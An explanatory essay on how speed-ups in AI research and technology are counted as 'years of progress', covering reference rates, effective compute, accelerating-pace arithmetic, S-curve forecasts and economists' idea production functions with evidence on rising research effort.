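# Exponential growth in AI research and how rates of progress translate into calendar time

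## What does it mean to fit several years of progress into one?

Forecasters often describe the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) as a large amount of progress in a short time. One common claim is that AI could bring "a century in a decade", meaning that in ten years the world could make the discoveries and inventions that would otherwise take a hundred. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that this is likely once AI systems can stand in for human researchers. Another claim is about recent progress in AI itself. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks studying internal data at the AI company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company had made roughly two years of progress in one. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic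 is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote the more concrete claim that Anthropic's models gained about as much on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

Both claims come from dividing an amount of progress by the earlier pace of progress, which gives a number of years. Suppose that batteries used to store 5 percent more energy per kilogram each year, and that this year's batteries store 10.25 percent more than last year's. That gain would have taken two years at the old pace, since 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025, so the year brought two *years of progress*.

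A year of progress is therefore the amount of progress that would have taken a year at a chosen past pace. That past pace, 5 percent a year for the batteries, is the *reference rate*. The *speed-up* is the current pace divided by the reference rate, so the batteries have a speed-up of 2.

A speed-up measured over a period is an average, and its size depends on the length of the period. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate the chance that AI systems doing AI research would fit three years of AI progress into one year, and the chance that they would fit it into four months. The same three years of progress would be an average speed-up of 3 over one year, or 9 over four months. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires an average speed-up of 10, but the pace could start well below that and end well above it.

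Counting progress in years is useful because much of life keeps its old speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster, so that the thirteen-day Cuban Missile Crisis is over in 31 hours. They also imagine the reverse, in which the century keeps its full length and its technology but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They don't expect every field to speed up equally, so "a century in a decade" is an average over fields as well as over years. Mathematics and computer science could gain a great deal from abundant thinking, but drug development could gain much less because human trials are hard to speed up.

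### Growth, effort and effective compute

A quantity shows *exponential growth* when it grows by the same factor every year. Something that doubles every year goes 1, 2, 4, 8, while something that grows linearly might go 1, 2, 3, 4. The *doubling time*, which is how long the quantity takes to double, is about 18 years if it grows 4 percent a year and about three and a half months if it grows tenfold a year.

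METR's best-known measurement shows how to convert between the two descriptions. Its "time horizon" is the length of tasks AI models can usually finish, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's older estimate had this length doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the early-2026 update, puts the newer trend at about tenfold a year, which means the doubling time roughly halved.

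Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each period, so it makes sense to measure its pace in percentages or doublings rather than absolute amounts. If a computer's speed goes from 1 to 2 units in one year and from 2 to 4 the next, it has doubled each year. The pace is the same in both years, although the second year added twice as many units.

AI progress is usually measured in *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If a developer trains a new model with 4.5 times the computing power of the last one, and better algorithms make each unit of computing three times as effective, effective compute rises 13.5-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that computing power and algorithmic efficiency for leading models grow by these factors each year, and they round the product to "over 10x".

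OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-4, released about four years apart, give some sense of the scale. Computing power for training rose about 10,000-fold between them. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit algorithms with a further factor of 5 to 50, which puts the rise in effective compute somewhere between a hundred thousand and a million. GPT-2 produced grammatical but essentially meaningless text, while GPT-4 could give usable answers to questions about science and law. Effective compute measures how much more computing a developer would have needed without the new ideas. It is a measure of inputs, so tests or experience are needed to show how much a tenfold rise improves ability.

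*Research effort* is the amount of research that people and AI systems do in a year, measured in equivalent human researchers. A laboratory with 200 researchers, whose AI systems contribute as much as another 100 would, has a research effort of 300. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this unit to the whole world. In their definition, AI reaches parity with human research when it contributes as much as doubling the number of researchers would. They estimate that the world has roughly ten million working researchers and that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, so one year's growth from that level adds the equivalent of about 400,000 researchers.

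Measuring progress in years is convenient, but it requires a judgement about which output to count, and the result applies only to that output. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, produced more than 200 million predicted structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods at their current rate would have needed 80 years to match one year of its output. Counted by structures, structural biology had 80 years of progress in one, but hardly anyone would say the same of biology, or even of the study of proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves note that experiments also reveal things about a protein's function that AlphaFold does not predict.

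### The reference rate is a choice

Three kinds of reference rate are in use, and they differ in what they measure as well as in period.

To measure progress in technology generally, MacAskill and Moorhouse use *total factor productivity* (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists use TFP to measure technology because it captures the growth in output that extra workers and machines do not explain. MacAskill and Moorhouse put TFP growth over the past century at 1.25 percent a year, which compounds to about a 3.5-fold rise. "A century in a decade" therefore means the same rise in ten years, or growth of about 13 percent a year. TFP is a fairly narrow measure of the progress they have in mind. Their list of the last century's advances includes quantum theory, Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the atomic bomb, which affect TFP only to the extent that they eventually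 raise output.

For AI, Davidson and Houlden measure progress in effective compute and count a tenfold rise as one year, so three years of progress are a thousandfold rise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used a similar measure with a different rate. It set a threshold at AI progress fast enough to fit two years' worth, at the average pace of early 2018 to early 2024, into one year. Anthropic estimated that pace at 35-fold a year, the product of 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for algorithms, and an informal estimate of 3 for improvements after the main training run, such as better prompting and tool use. Two years at that pace are a rise of 35 × 35, or about a thousandfold.

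So a thousandfold rise in effective compute counts as three years of progress at Davidson and Houlden's rate and two at Anthropic's, even though the AI systems are the same. Most of the gap comes from that last factor of 3, which is based on the company's informal estimate. "Two years in one" and "three years in one" may therefore describe the same forecast in different documents.

Davidson and Houlden hold computing hardware constant and let only software improve, but they state their results in years of *total* AI progress, from hardware and software together. Since they credit software with half of recent progress, their "three years in one" means six years of software progress in one. The same year can therefore be described as a speed-up of 3 in total progress or 6 in software progress.

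METR's reference rate is one company's past rate of progress, measured from March 2024 to October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, maintained by the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmark scores into a single number. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) quotes METR's result that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, the kind a computer can grade.

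Points on such an index are hard to interpret until they are converted into time. dprkay (2026) did this in *dprkay's Shortform* for two pairs of Anthropic models, each pair 1.6 to 1.7 points apart. At the recent trend of about 29 points a year, that gap is three weeks of progress. At the older trend of about 15 points a year (29 divided by 1.9), it is five to six weeks.

The choice of whose past trend to use matters at least as much. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out after METR's report that the industry's best scores on the ordinary Epoch index had already begun to climb about twice as fast in 2024, mainly because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's own trend steepened by a similar factor, but only in late 2025. Anthropic's speed-up is therefore about 2 relative to its own earlier trend but, by nostalgebraist's reading of the slopes, only somewhat above 1 relative to the pace OpenAI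 had set since 2024. Whether the two changes have the same cause is a separate and harder question.

Several years of progress on one measure may be only one year on another. Effective compute could rise a thousandfold in a year when TFP grew by its usual 1.25 percent. At Davidson and Houlden's rate, that would be three years of AI progress in a year of ordinary technological progress. Fitting a century of technological progress into a decade requires both the AI progress and for AI to speed up research across the economy.

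### Three things that can grow exponentially

The practice of counting progress in years at a fixed rate goes back at least to *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). Kurzweil predicted that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, rather than 100. The essay describes a panel at which a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that it would take a hundred years at the current rate, but he thought the rate was doubling every decade, so he expected it to take 25 calendar years.

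By the same reasoning, past progress amounts to fewer years when measured at a later, faster rate. Kurzweil estimated that the whole twentieth century amounted to about 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Measured by total factor productivity (TFP), which grew at a roughly constant percentage rate from 1930 on, the century amounts to much closer to 100 years. The estimates differ because Kurzweil was tracking the "paradigm shift rate", or how often new methods replace old ones. This rate has no agreed unit, so his estimate that it doubles every decade is hard to check, whereas an estimate of TFP growth can at least be corrected.

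This disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the phrase "exponential progress", which can refer to research effort, to the level of a technology, or to the pace at which that level rises. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, research effort and the level of technology both grew exponentially over the past century, at about 4 percent and 1.25 percent a year, while the pace hardly changed. Kurzweil's forecast requires the pace itself to grow exponentially, which is a much stronger condition. His best evidence comes from computers. He estimates that the doubling time for the computing speed a given sum of money bought shrank from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by 2001.

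These meanings are easy to confuse. Anthropic's threshold came to read "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which could be read as a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) reworded it in April to clarify that it meant a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole advance. Doubling researchers' productivity raises research effort, but whether it also doubles the pace of progress depends on how much of the extra work duplicates other work or waits for computing time, and on whether the next improvement is harder to find than the last.

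Forecasts of compressed progress depend on how growth in one of these quantities leads to growth in another. Over the past century, effort rose steadily while the pace of progress stayed the same. AI adds a possible link in the other direction, because a better AI system can itself do research and so add to the effort that goes into improving AI.

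## Does steady exponential growth compress time by itself?

Whether steady exponential growth compresses time depends on the unit of progress. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows tenfold every year, reaching 10 after one year, 100 after two and 1,000 after three. If each tenfold increase counts as one unit, the quantity gains one unit a year. With a reference rate of one unit a year, each calendar year brings one year of progress, so growth does not compress time.

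Counting absolute units gives a very different answer for the same quantity. It gains 9 units in the first year, 90 in the second and 900 in the third. If the first year's 9 units count as one year of progress, the second year brings ten years of progress, the third a hundred, and the tenth a billion.

Kurzweil writes that it took ninety years for computing to reach the first million instructions per second for a thousand dollars, and that by 2001 the industry was adding that much every day. In absolute units, the daily gain was about 33,000 times the average over those ninety years, but the rate of doubling had only tripled since the first half of the twentieth century, from once every three years to once a year.

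Absolute units make sense for things that people use in bulk. A solar industry that doubles its output each year adds twice as much electricity each year as the year before. An absolute unit of AI ability is much harder to define. An extra hour is a large gain for a model whose time horizon is ten minutes, but a very small one for a model that can already finish a month's work. Doublings work better, though they need not be equal steps either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, plots the time each task takes a person against its estimated difficulty for AI. Doubling the time need not add the same difficulty for short tasks as for long ones.

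Measurement errors also affect doubling times less than they affect the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's estimates to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those human times could move the models' horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the ratios between them. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the ratios too.

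If progress is counted in doublings, steady exponential growth doesn't compress time, and progress speeds up only when the growth rate rises. *METR Time Horizons* works through a case in which the horizon doubles every 3.5 months for two years and then goes back to doubling every seven. Over those two years, the horizon doubles about 6.9 times instead of 3.4. It ends up about ten times as long as it would have been on the old trend, a lead worth about two years of progress at the old rate. Four years of progress therefore take two calendar years, a speed-up of 2.

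### When the pace itself grows

A change of that kind raises the pace once. Kurzweil's forecast has the pace rising year after year, which leads to much larger numbers.

The pace of research is measured here in years of progress per calendar year, starting at 1, the reference rate. If the pace grows continuously at a constant rate k, it reaches e^(kt) after t years, where e is about 2.718. It doubles every 0.693/k years, since 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. With k = 0.1, the pace doubles about every seven years.

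Now consider a single day. The progress made that day is the pace times the length of the day. The pace also rises a little during the day, by k times the pace times the length of the day, because k is its growth rate. The rise in the pace is therefore k times the progress made. This holds for every day, so over T years the whole rise in the pace is k times the whole amount of progress. The pace goes from 1 to e^(kT), a rise of e^(kT) − 1, and dividing by k gives the total:

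years of progress = (e^(kT) − 1) / k

If the pace doubles every two years, k is 0.347 and the pace after ten years is 32 times its starting level. The decade then contains (32 − 1) / 0.347, or about 89, years of progress at the starting pace. The same calculation gives these results for a decade with other doubling times.

| Pace doubles every | k | Pace after ten years | Years of progress in the decade | Share made in the last two years |
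|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20% |
| 10 years | 0.069 | 2 | 14 | 26% |
| 5 years | 0.139 | 4 | 22 | 32% |
| 2 years | 0.347 | 32 | 89 | 52% |
| 1 year | 0.693 | 1,024 | 1,476 | 75% |

To fit a century of progress into a decade, k must give 100 years when T is 10. In this formula k can't be isolated with ordinary algebra, but it can be found by trial and error. A k of 0.35 gives 92 years and a k of 0.37 gives 107, so the answer is close to 0.36. At that value, the pace doubles about every 1.9 years and ends the decade at 37 times the reference rate.

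A constant tenfold speed-up also brings a century of progress in a decade, but spreads it evenly. After five years it has brought 50 years of progress, while the growing pace has brought 14. The growing pace does not reach tenfold until more than six years in, and half of the century's progress comes after the eighth year. Under the constant speed-up, a government preparing for "a century in a decade" would face ten years of change every year from the start. Under the growing pace, it would have several fairly ordinary years before change accelerated, with 31 years of progress in the final year alone.

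Because so much of the gain comes late, an early end to the growth removes most of it. Suppose the pace grows as before for five years and then levels off at 6.1 times the reference rate. The decade then produces 45 years of progress instead of 100. If the pace falls back to the reference rate after five years, the decade produces only 19 years of progress.

Small errors in k matter for the same reason. Raising k by 10 percent turns the century of progress into 132 years, and lowering it by 10 percent turns it into 77. Over twenty years, the same errors give a range of about 2,100 to 7,100 years. Early results do little to narrow down k. After two years, a pace that doubles every 1.9 years produces 2.9 years of progress, and one that doubles every five years produces 2.3. After ten years, the totals are 100 and 22.

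Forecasters have to estimate k from changes in the pace, which are harder to measure than the pace itself. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection of tasks from 170 to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That raised the measured pace by a factor of about 1.26 without any new progress. The choice of period affects the estimate even more, since METR's doubling time is 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 89 days for the trend since 2024.

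Suppose a forecaster finds that the pace has doubled in two years, but this ratio could be wrong by a factor of 1.25 either way. The true rise is then between 1.6-fold and 2.5-fold. If the same rise repeats every two years, the decade brings between 40 and 211 years of progress.

A single measured speed-up doesn't determine k. If Anthropic's pace stays at METR's estimate of 2 years of progress per calendar year, the next decade will bring 20 years of progress. If the pace starts at 2 and doubles every year, the decade will bring nearly 3,000 years of progress.

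### Kurzweil's 20,000 years

Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century assumes that the pace doubles every ten years, so k is about 0.0693. Over a century the pace doubles ten times, to 1,024 times its starting value. The formula then gives 1,023 divided by 0.0693, or about 14,760 years of progress.

The higher figure comes from counting each whole decade at the pace reached at its end. The first decade contributes 20 years, the second 40, and so on up to 10,240 for the last, for a total of 20,460. The same method reproduces another of Kurzweil's claims, that a century of progress would take 25 calendar years. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he put this as four times the progress of the twentieth century in 25 years. The first two decades contribute 60 years, and half of the third contributes another 40. If the pace rises smoothly instead, 25 calendar years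 bring only 67 years of progress, and a century of progress takes about 30 years.

Brand's *Escape velocity* summarises a talk in which Kurzweil expected 10,000 years of progress in the next 90 years and 20,000 in the next 100. Those figures also fit the closing-pace method, and half of the progress forecast for the century comes in its final decade.

Kurzweil also writes that the acceleration is itself speeding up, which would raise the total, so 20,000 may be a fair rounding of his wider view, though it does not follow from a doubling every decade. An error of about a third is small compared with the uncertainty from the doubling time. If the pace doubled every twelve years, the century would bring about 5,600 years of progress, and if it doubled every eight, about 67,000. Kurzweil's evidence on how often new methods replace old ones is far too weak to distinguish between these doubling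 times.

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, estimated that the twentieth century's achievements equaled about twenty years of progress at the 2000 rate. He expected the world to make that much progress again in fourteen years, and then again in seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, continues this halving. By the fifteenth step, about 27 years on, a twentieth century's worth of change would take roughly eight hours, which Bess considers absurd.

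If the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive blocks of progress, each equal to twenty years at the starting rate, take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the fifteenth still takes eleven months. The times would keep halving only if the growth rate, k, also rose, meaning that growth sped itself up.

### Do exponential trends last?

All these totals assume that the growth continues. The main objection is that exponential trends in technology often flatten into S-curves, which rise slowly, then steeply, then level off.

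In the logistic curve, which is the standard S-curve, a quantity y grows each year by g × y × (1 − y/L), where g is the initial growth rate and L is a ceiling. While y is far below L, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth looks exponential. When y reaches half of L, the percentage growth rate has fallen to half of g, so y is doubling at half its original pace. Yet the yearly gain in absolute units is largest at this same point, called the inflection point, and shrinks afterward.

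Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic S-curve to METR's time horizons for fifteen leading models. They found an inflection point in June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so this fit implies that time horizons would never exceed double their June 2025 level.

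Ge and colleagues' curve has a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340, but the comparison is biased towards their curve. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives each doubling the same weight. Ge and colleagues measured the errors in absolute units, so a few recent models with horizons of hours affect the average far more than early ones with horizons of seconds or minutes. They acknowledge that the two curves minimise different errors. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are rather than to make one.

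The curve quickly failed as a forecast. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on mistaken predictions of this kind, reports that the next model released after the analysis was well above the curve. In November 2026, METR's researchers were still finding rapid gains in the abilities that matter for AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

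This often happens to S-curve forecasts. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain that early data reveal a lot about the growth rate and almost nothing about the ceiling. They construct a family of curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Before that point, even unlimited, error-free data could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Curves fitted to noisy data tend to place the inflection point close to the date of the forecast, whenever it is made. For example, forecasters have repeatedly announced an imminent peak in world oil production while production kept rising. In July 2020, a paper using a more sophisticated version of the method predicted a total of 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021, the count was at least ten times that.

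These failures show that a slowdown is hard to date, but they don't rule one out. The same lack of information undermines confidence that growth will stay exponential. METR's trend line fits its data closely, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit), but an exponential would fit the early part of an S-curve just as well.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new one takes over when the old one is exhausted. He counts five computing technologies: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each ran into limits, but computing power per dollar kept growing. He expected integrated circuits to reach their limits by 2019 and three-dimensional molecular computing to replace them. AI companies still train their models on integrated circuits in 2026, so that transition is at least late.

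Ge and colleagues express this idea mathematically by treating an AI model's ability as a product of several S-curves, including one for the basic language model and another for reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began to train into models in 2024. When quantities multiply, their percentage growth rates add. Each component contributes to overall growth until it flattens, so staggered S-curves can look like one long exponential until the last one flattens. They estimate that the language-model component passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026, after which further exponential growth would need another breakthrough. Kurzweil is confident that such breakthroughs will keep arriving, but Ge and colleagues see no guarantee that they will.

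Even a steady supply of replacements would only keep the exponential going. If each new technology doubles in performance as often as the last one did, each calendar year still brings one year's worth of progress, counted in doublings. To compress time, the new technologies must improve faster than the old ones. Kurzweil's figures suggest that this happened in computing for most of the twentieth century, but computing is only one field, and its progress was unusually fast.

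Chains of technologies sometimes end. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engines, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Kurzweil himself expects his law to stop holding, but only once intelligent machines are using nearly all the matter and energy in our part of the universe for computation.

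When nobody understands what drives a trend, the essay proposes Lindy's law as a default, which predicts that the trend will last about as long again as it already has. If we count the rapid growth of AI from 2019, the rule gives even odds that it will continue for at least another seven years. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent. The rule is meant for total ignorance, but forecasters know some of what drives AI progress, including how much data centres cost and how fast companies are building them.

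*METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because it attributed the recent pace partly to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but not once it had become a large part. Cost also stalled the airspeed record. For technology in general, whether growth keeps its pace depends largely on whether each doubling takes more research than the one before.

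## Does steady progress need exponentially growing effort?

Science has grown exponentially for about three centuries. In 1951, the physicist and historian Derek de Solla Price showed that the number of papers in a single field had grown exponentially from about 1760 to 1880, and his book *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) covered science as a whole. As Pendlebury recounts in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, Price found that the number of journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early eighteenth century. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Big Science*, put the doubling time of the scientific literature at 12 years, so growth has hardly slowed.

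Wang and Barabási also give the well-known figure that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now. This follows from steady exponential growth and isn't specific to the present. If the number of people entering science doubles every 15 years and each of them lives another 40 years, then 84 percent of all scientists up to any given date, whether 1800 or 2026, are alive on that date.

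Price knew that the growth had to end. The numbers had already risen about a hundred-thousandfold, and a further hundredfold rise would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog" (*Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*, Today in Science History). At his doubling times, a hundredfold rise takes 66 to 100 years.

Counts of papers or scientists measure how much research people do, but discoveries need not grow as fast. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher took up this problem in *Scientific Progress* (1978). In *Moral issues relating to the economics of new knowledge* (1982), he asked whether a fixed amount of effort keeps yielding equally significant results. He thought it does not. In his view, science had made important advances at a roughly constant rate while the effort behind them grew exponentially, so each advance must have required several times as much effort as the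 one before. He called this the *law of logarithmic returns*, because progress rises with the logarithm of the total effort.

Suppose a field makes its first step of progress after a total of 10 units of work, its second after 100 and its third after 1,000. If it does 10 units of work a year, it will reach the first step after one year, the second after ten and the third after a hundred. To make one step every year, it would have to multiply its total work by ten every year. Rescher therefore expected science to keep advancing, but ever more slowly, once society could no longer increase the effort it put in.

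Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also argues for logarithmic returns, considers the law a good first approximation, much like Moore's law for computer chips. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* compares the law with publication data from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics and finds that it fits except in the early phases of each discipline. These tests are hard to trust completely because somebody has to decide which results count as important. Economists avoid that judgement by measuring how much research raises output.

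### More researchers, but no faster growth

Around 1990, Paul Romer and several other economists built models in which growth comes from research. In these models, the growth rate of technology is a constant times the number of researchers. If 100,000 researchers can improve technology by 1 percent this year, the same number can improve it by another 1 percent every year after that. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, so a government could raise growth permanently by subsidising research.

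The economist Charles Jones compared this prediction with the historical record in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995). He reported that the number of scientists and engineers doing research and development (R&D) in the United States rose from fewer than 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. The equation implies that American growth should have risen about fivefold, from roughly 2 to 10 percent a year. Instead, growth in total factor productivity (TFP) showed no clear trend. Japan's research workforce more than tripled between 1965 and 1987, while its TFP growth declined.

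Growth in income per person was just as steady. An economist in 1929 who extended the American trend since 1880 would have overestimated income in 1987 by no more than about 5 percent. Average growth was 1.81 percent a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.91 percent from 1950 to 1987. The margin of error on that difference is wide enough that growth could have risen by as much as 1.88 percentage points, but even that would only have doubled the growth rate.

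Ideas spread between countries, so a country's economic growth depends partly on research done elsewhere. Jones found that this didn't reconcile the models with the data, because research effort rose steeply in France, Germany, Japan and the United States alike. Some other influence on economic growth could have offset the rise in research only by worsening exponentially at just the right rate.

### The idea production function

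In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones changed the models so that research can become harder as technology advances. Economists now usually write the relationship, known as an *idea production function*, like this:

growth of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort per year, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The left side is the percentage growth rate of A, which is the pace of progress.

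The *parallel exponent*, λ, describes how the pace of research changes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is 0.75, doubling the effort multiplies the pace by 2^0.75, or about 1.68. The pace can less than double because teams duplicate each other's work, or because laboratories hire less able people as they expand.

The *difficulty exponent*, β, describes how much harder further improvement becomes as technology advances. If β is 2.4, doubling A divides the pace by 2^2.4, or about 5.3, unless effort rises. The exponent reflects the net effect of easier ideas running out and advances helping later research, as when better computers speed up calculations. If β is zero and λ is 1, the function becomes the equation that Jones rejected.

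For progress to be steady, the growth rate of A must be constant, so the right side of the equation must be constant too. Effort pushes it up through S^λ, and technology pulls it down through A^(−β). Raising a quantity to a power multiplies its growth rate by that power, so S^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of S, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. These must be equal, which gives:

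growth of A = λ × growth of S / β

With λ at 0.75, β at 2.4 and effort growing 4 percent a year, technology grows 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses these values, and 1.25 percent is also its reference rate for technology in general. The estimate of β comes from the same century of growth as the reference rate, so the match between the calculated rate and the reference rate is not independent evidence for the equation.

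The historical record also gives little information about λ and β separately. The estimate of β is 3.1 if λ is set to 1 and 2.4 if λ is set to 0.75, but the ratio λ/β barely changes, from 0.32 to 0.31. Only the ratio matters for steady growth, but λ itself matters when effort changes suddenly. A tenfold jump in effort would raise the pace tenfold at first if λ were 1, but only 5.6-fold if it were 0.75.

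The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research*, r. When effort has grown exponentially for a long time, the total research ever done grows at the same rate as the yearly amount, so the steady-state formula implies that each doubling of total research brings r doublings of technology. With r at 0.31, technology doubles each time total research rises about ninefold, which is a quantitative form of Rescher's law.

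### What it takes to change the pace

Steady exponential growth in effort therefore produces steady progress, and only faster growth in effort permanently speeds up progress. The table shows four cases with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, all starting from steady growth at the reference rate. It gives the pace as a multiple of that rate.

| Research effort | Pace at the start | After 10 years | After 50 years | In the long run |
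|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops growing | 1 | 0.77 | 0.40 | falls towards 0 |
| Grows 4% a year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubles at once, then grows 4% a year | 1.68 | 1.43 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Grows 8% a year | 1 | 1.29 | 1.90 | 2 |

If effort stopped growing today, the next hundred years would produce about 46 years of progress. Doubling effort once speeds up progress a lot at first, but research then reaches harder problems sooner, and the pace falls back to one year of progress per calendar year. The world stays about 17 years of progress ahead of where it would have been. If effort grows 8 percent a year instead of 4, the pace eventually doubles, although after ten years it is only 29 percent higher.

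Research effort has to grow much faster if the pace of progress keeps rising. Kurzweil forecast that the pace would double every decade. For TFP growth to accelerate like this, research effort would have to grow about 13 percent a year at first, 17 percent after ten years and 41 percent after thirty.

Human researchers alone could not sustain that growth, because their number can grow faster than the population only while a rising share of workers go into research. Jones (2002) notes that this share tripled in the United States between 1950 and 1993, to a little over three quarters of a percent. The increase added about 2.6 percentage points to the annual growth of research effort, but the share cannot keep tripling. If it levelled off and the population grew 1 percent a year, technology would grow only about 0.3 percent a year, a quarter of the reference rate.

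Economists call this view *semi-endogenous growth*. Research produces the growth, but population growth and the exponents set its long-run rate. A subsidy that raises research spending lifts the level of technology, like the single doubling in the table, but doesn't change the long-run growth rate. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) builds a new model around this view, in which saving and research spending affect how rich an economy becomes but not how fast it grows in the long run. AI matters to this argument because AI systems could add research effort without waiting for population growth.

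### Measuring effort and output

Jones's evidence came from whole countries, and several economists replied that national totals could mislead. A larger economy may make more kinds of products, so the total number of researchers could rise sharply even if the number working on each product stayed the same. Each product could then improve at a constant rate with no loss of research productivity.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) answered this question by looking at individual products and firms as well as the whole economy. The 2017 working-paper version explains the method. For most fields, they measure research output as a percentage improvement, such as the yearly growth in crop yields. They measure research effort as R&D spending divided by the average income of men with at least four years of college. If a company spends $20 million on research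 when that average income is $100,000, its effort is 200 researchers. *Research productivity* is the percentage improvement divided by the effort.

Dividing spending by wages corrects for the rise in researchers' pay as the economy grows. Otherwise, effort would seem to rise even at a laboratory with the same staff, because the laboratory costs more every decade. The method also gives less weight to less able researchers, to the extent that they earn less, and it counts spending on equipment as if it were spending on staff.

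In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 percent a year, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Bloom and colleagues calculate that effort must double about every 13 years to keep growth constant. It doubled about every 16 years, and total factor productivity growth fell by slightly less than half over the period.

The input measure for the economy is fairly crude. It covers investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly R&D but also includes films, music and books, and it leaves out research abroad. Still, only enormous errors could hide a 23-fold increase. The national figures also address the possibility that each technology runs out of improvements but new technologies keep replacing it without extra research effort. In that case, research productivity would fall within each field but hold steady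 across the economy.

**Computer chips.** The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, which is continuous growth of 35 percent a year. Sustaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Had each researcher remained as productive as in 1971, chip density would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014. The factor of 18 depends on which research spending is included, since companies such as IBM and Samsung also do research on other things. Bloom and colleagues' narrowest industry-wide count gives a factor of 8 and their broadest gives 26. For Intel alone the factor is 347, but this reflects Intel's own growth more than the industry's, since Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

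**Crops.** American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. From 1969 to 2009, research effort on breeding and genetic modification rose 23-fold for corn and soybeans, 11-fold for cotton and 6-fold for wheat. When research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, effort rose much less, about 5-fold for corn and 2-fold for wheat. On this broader measure, research productivity still fell for three of the crops, but it rose by 1.3 percent a year for cotton.

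**Medicine.** Drug companies' research effort rose ninefold from 1970 to 2014, while the number of new drugs approved each year in the United States showed little trend until a late increase. Research productivity, measured as approvals per researcher, fell by a factor of 5. This measure counts minor and major drugs equally, so Bloom and colleagues also estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates for each disease and divided them by the number of publications about it.

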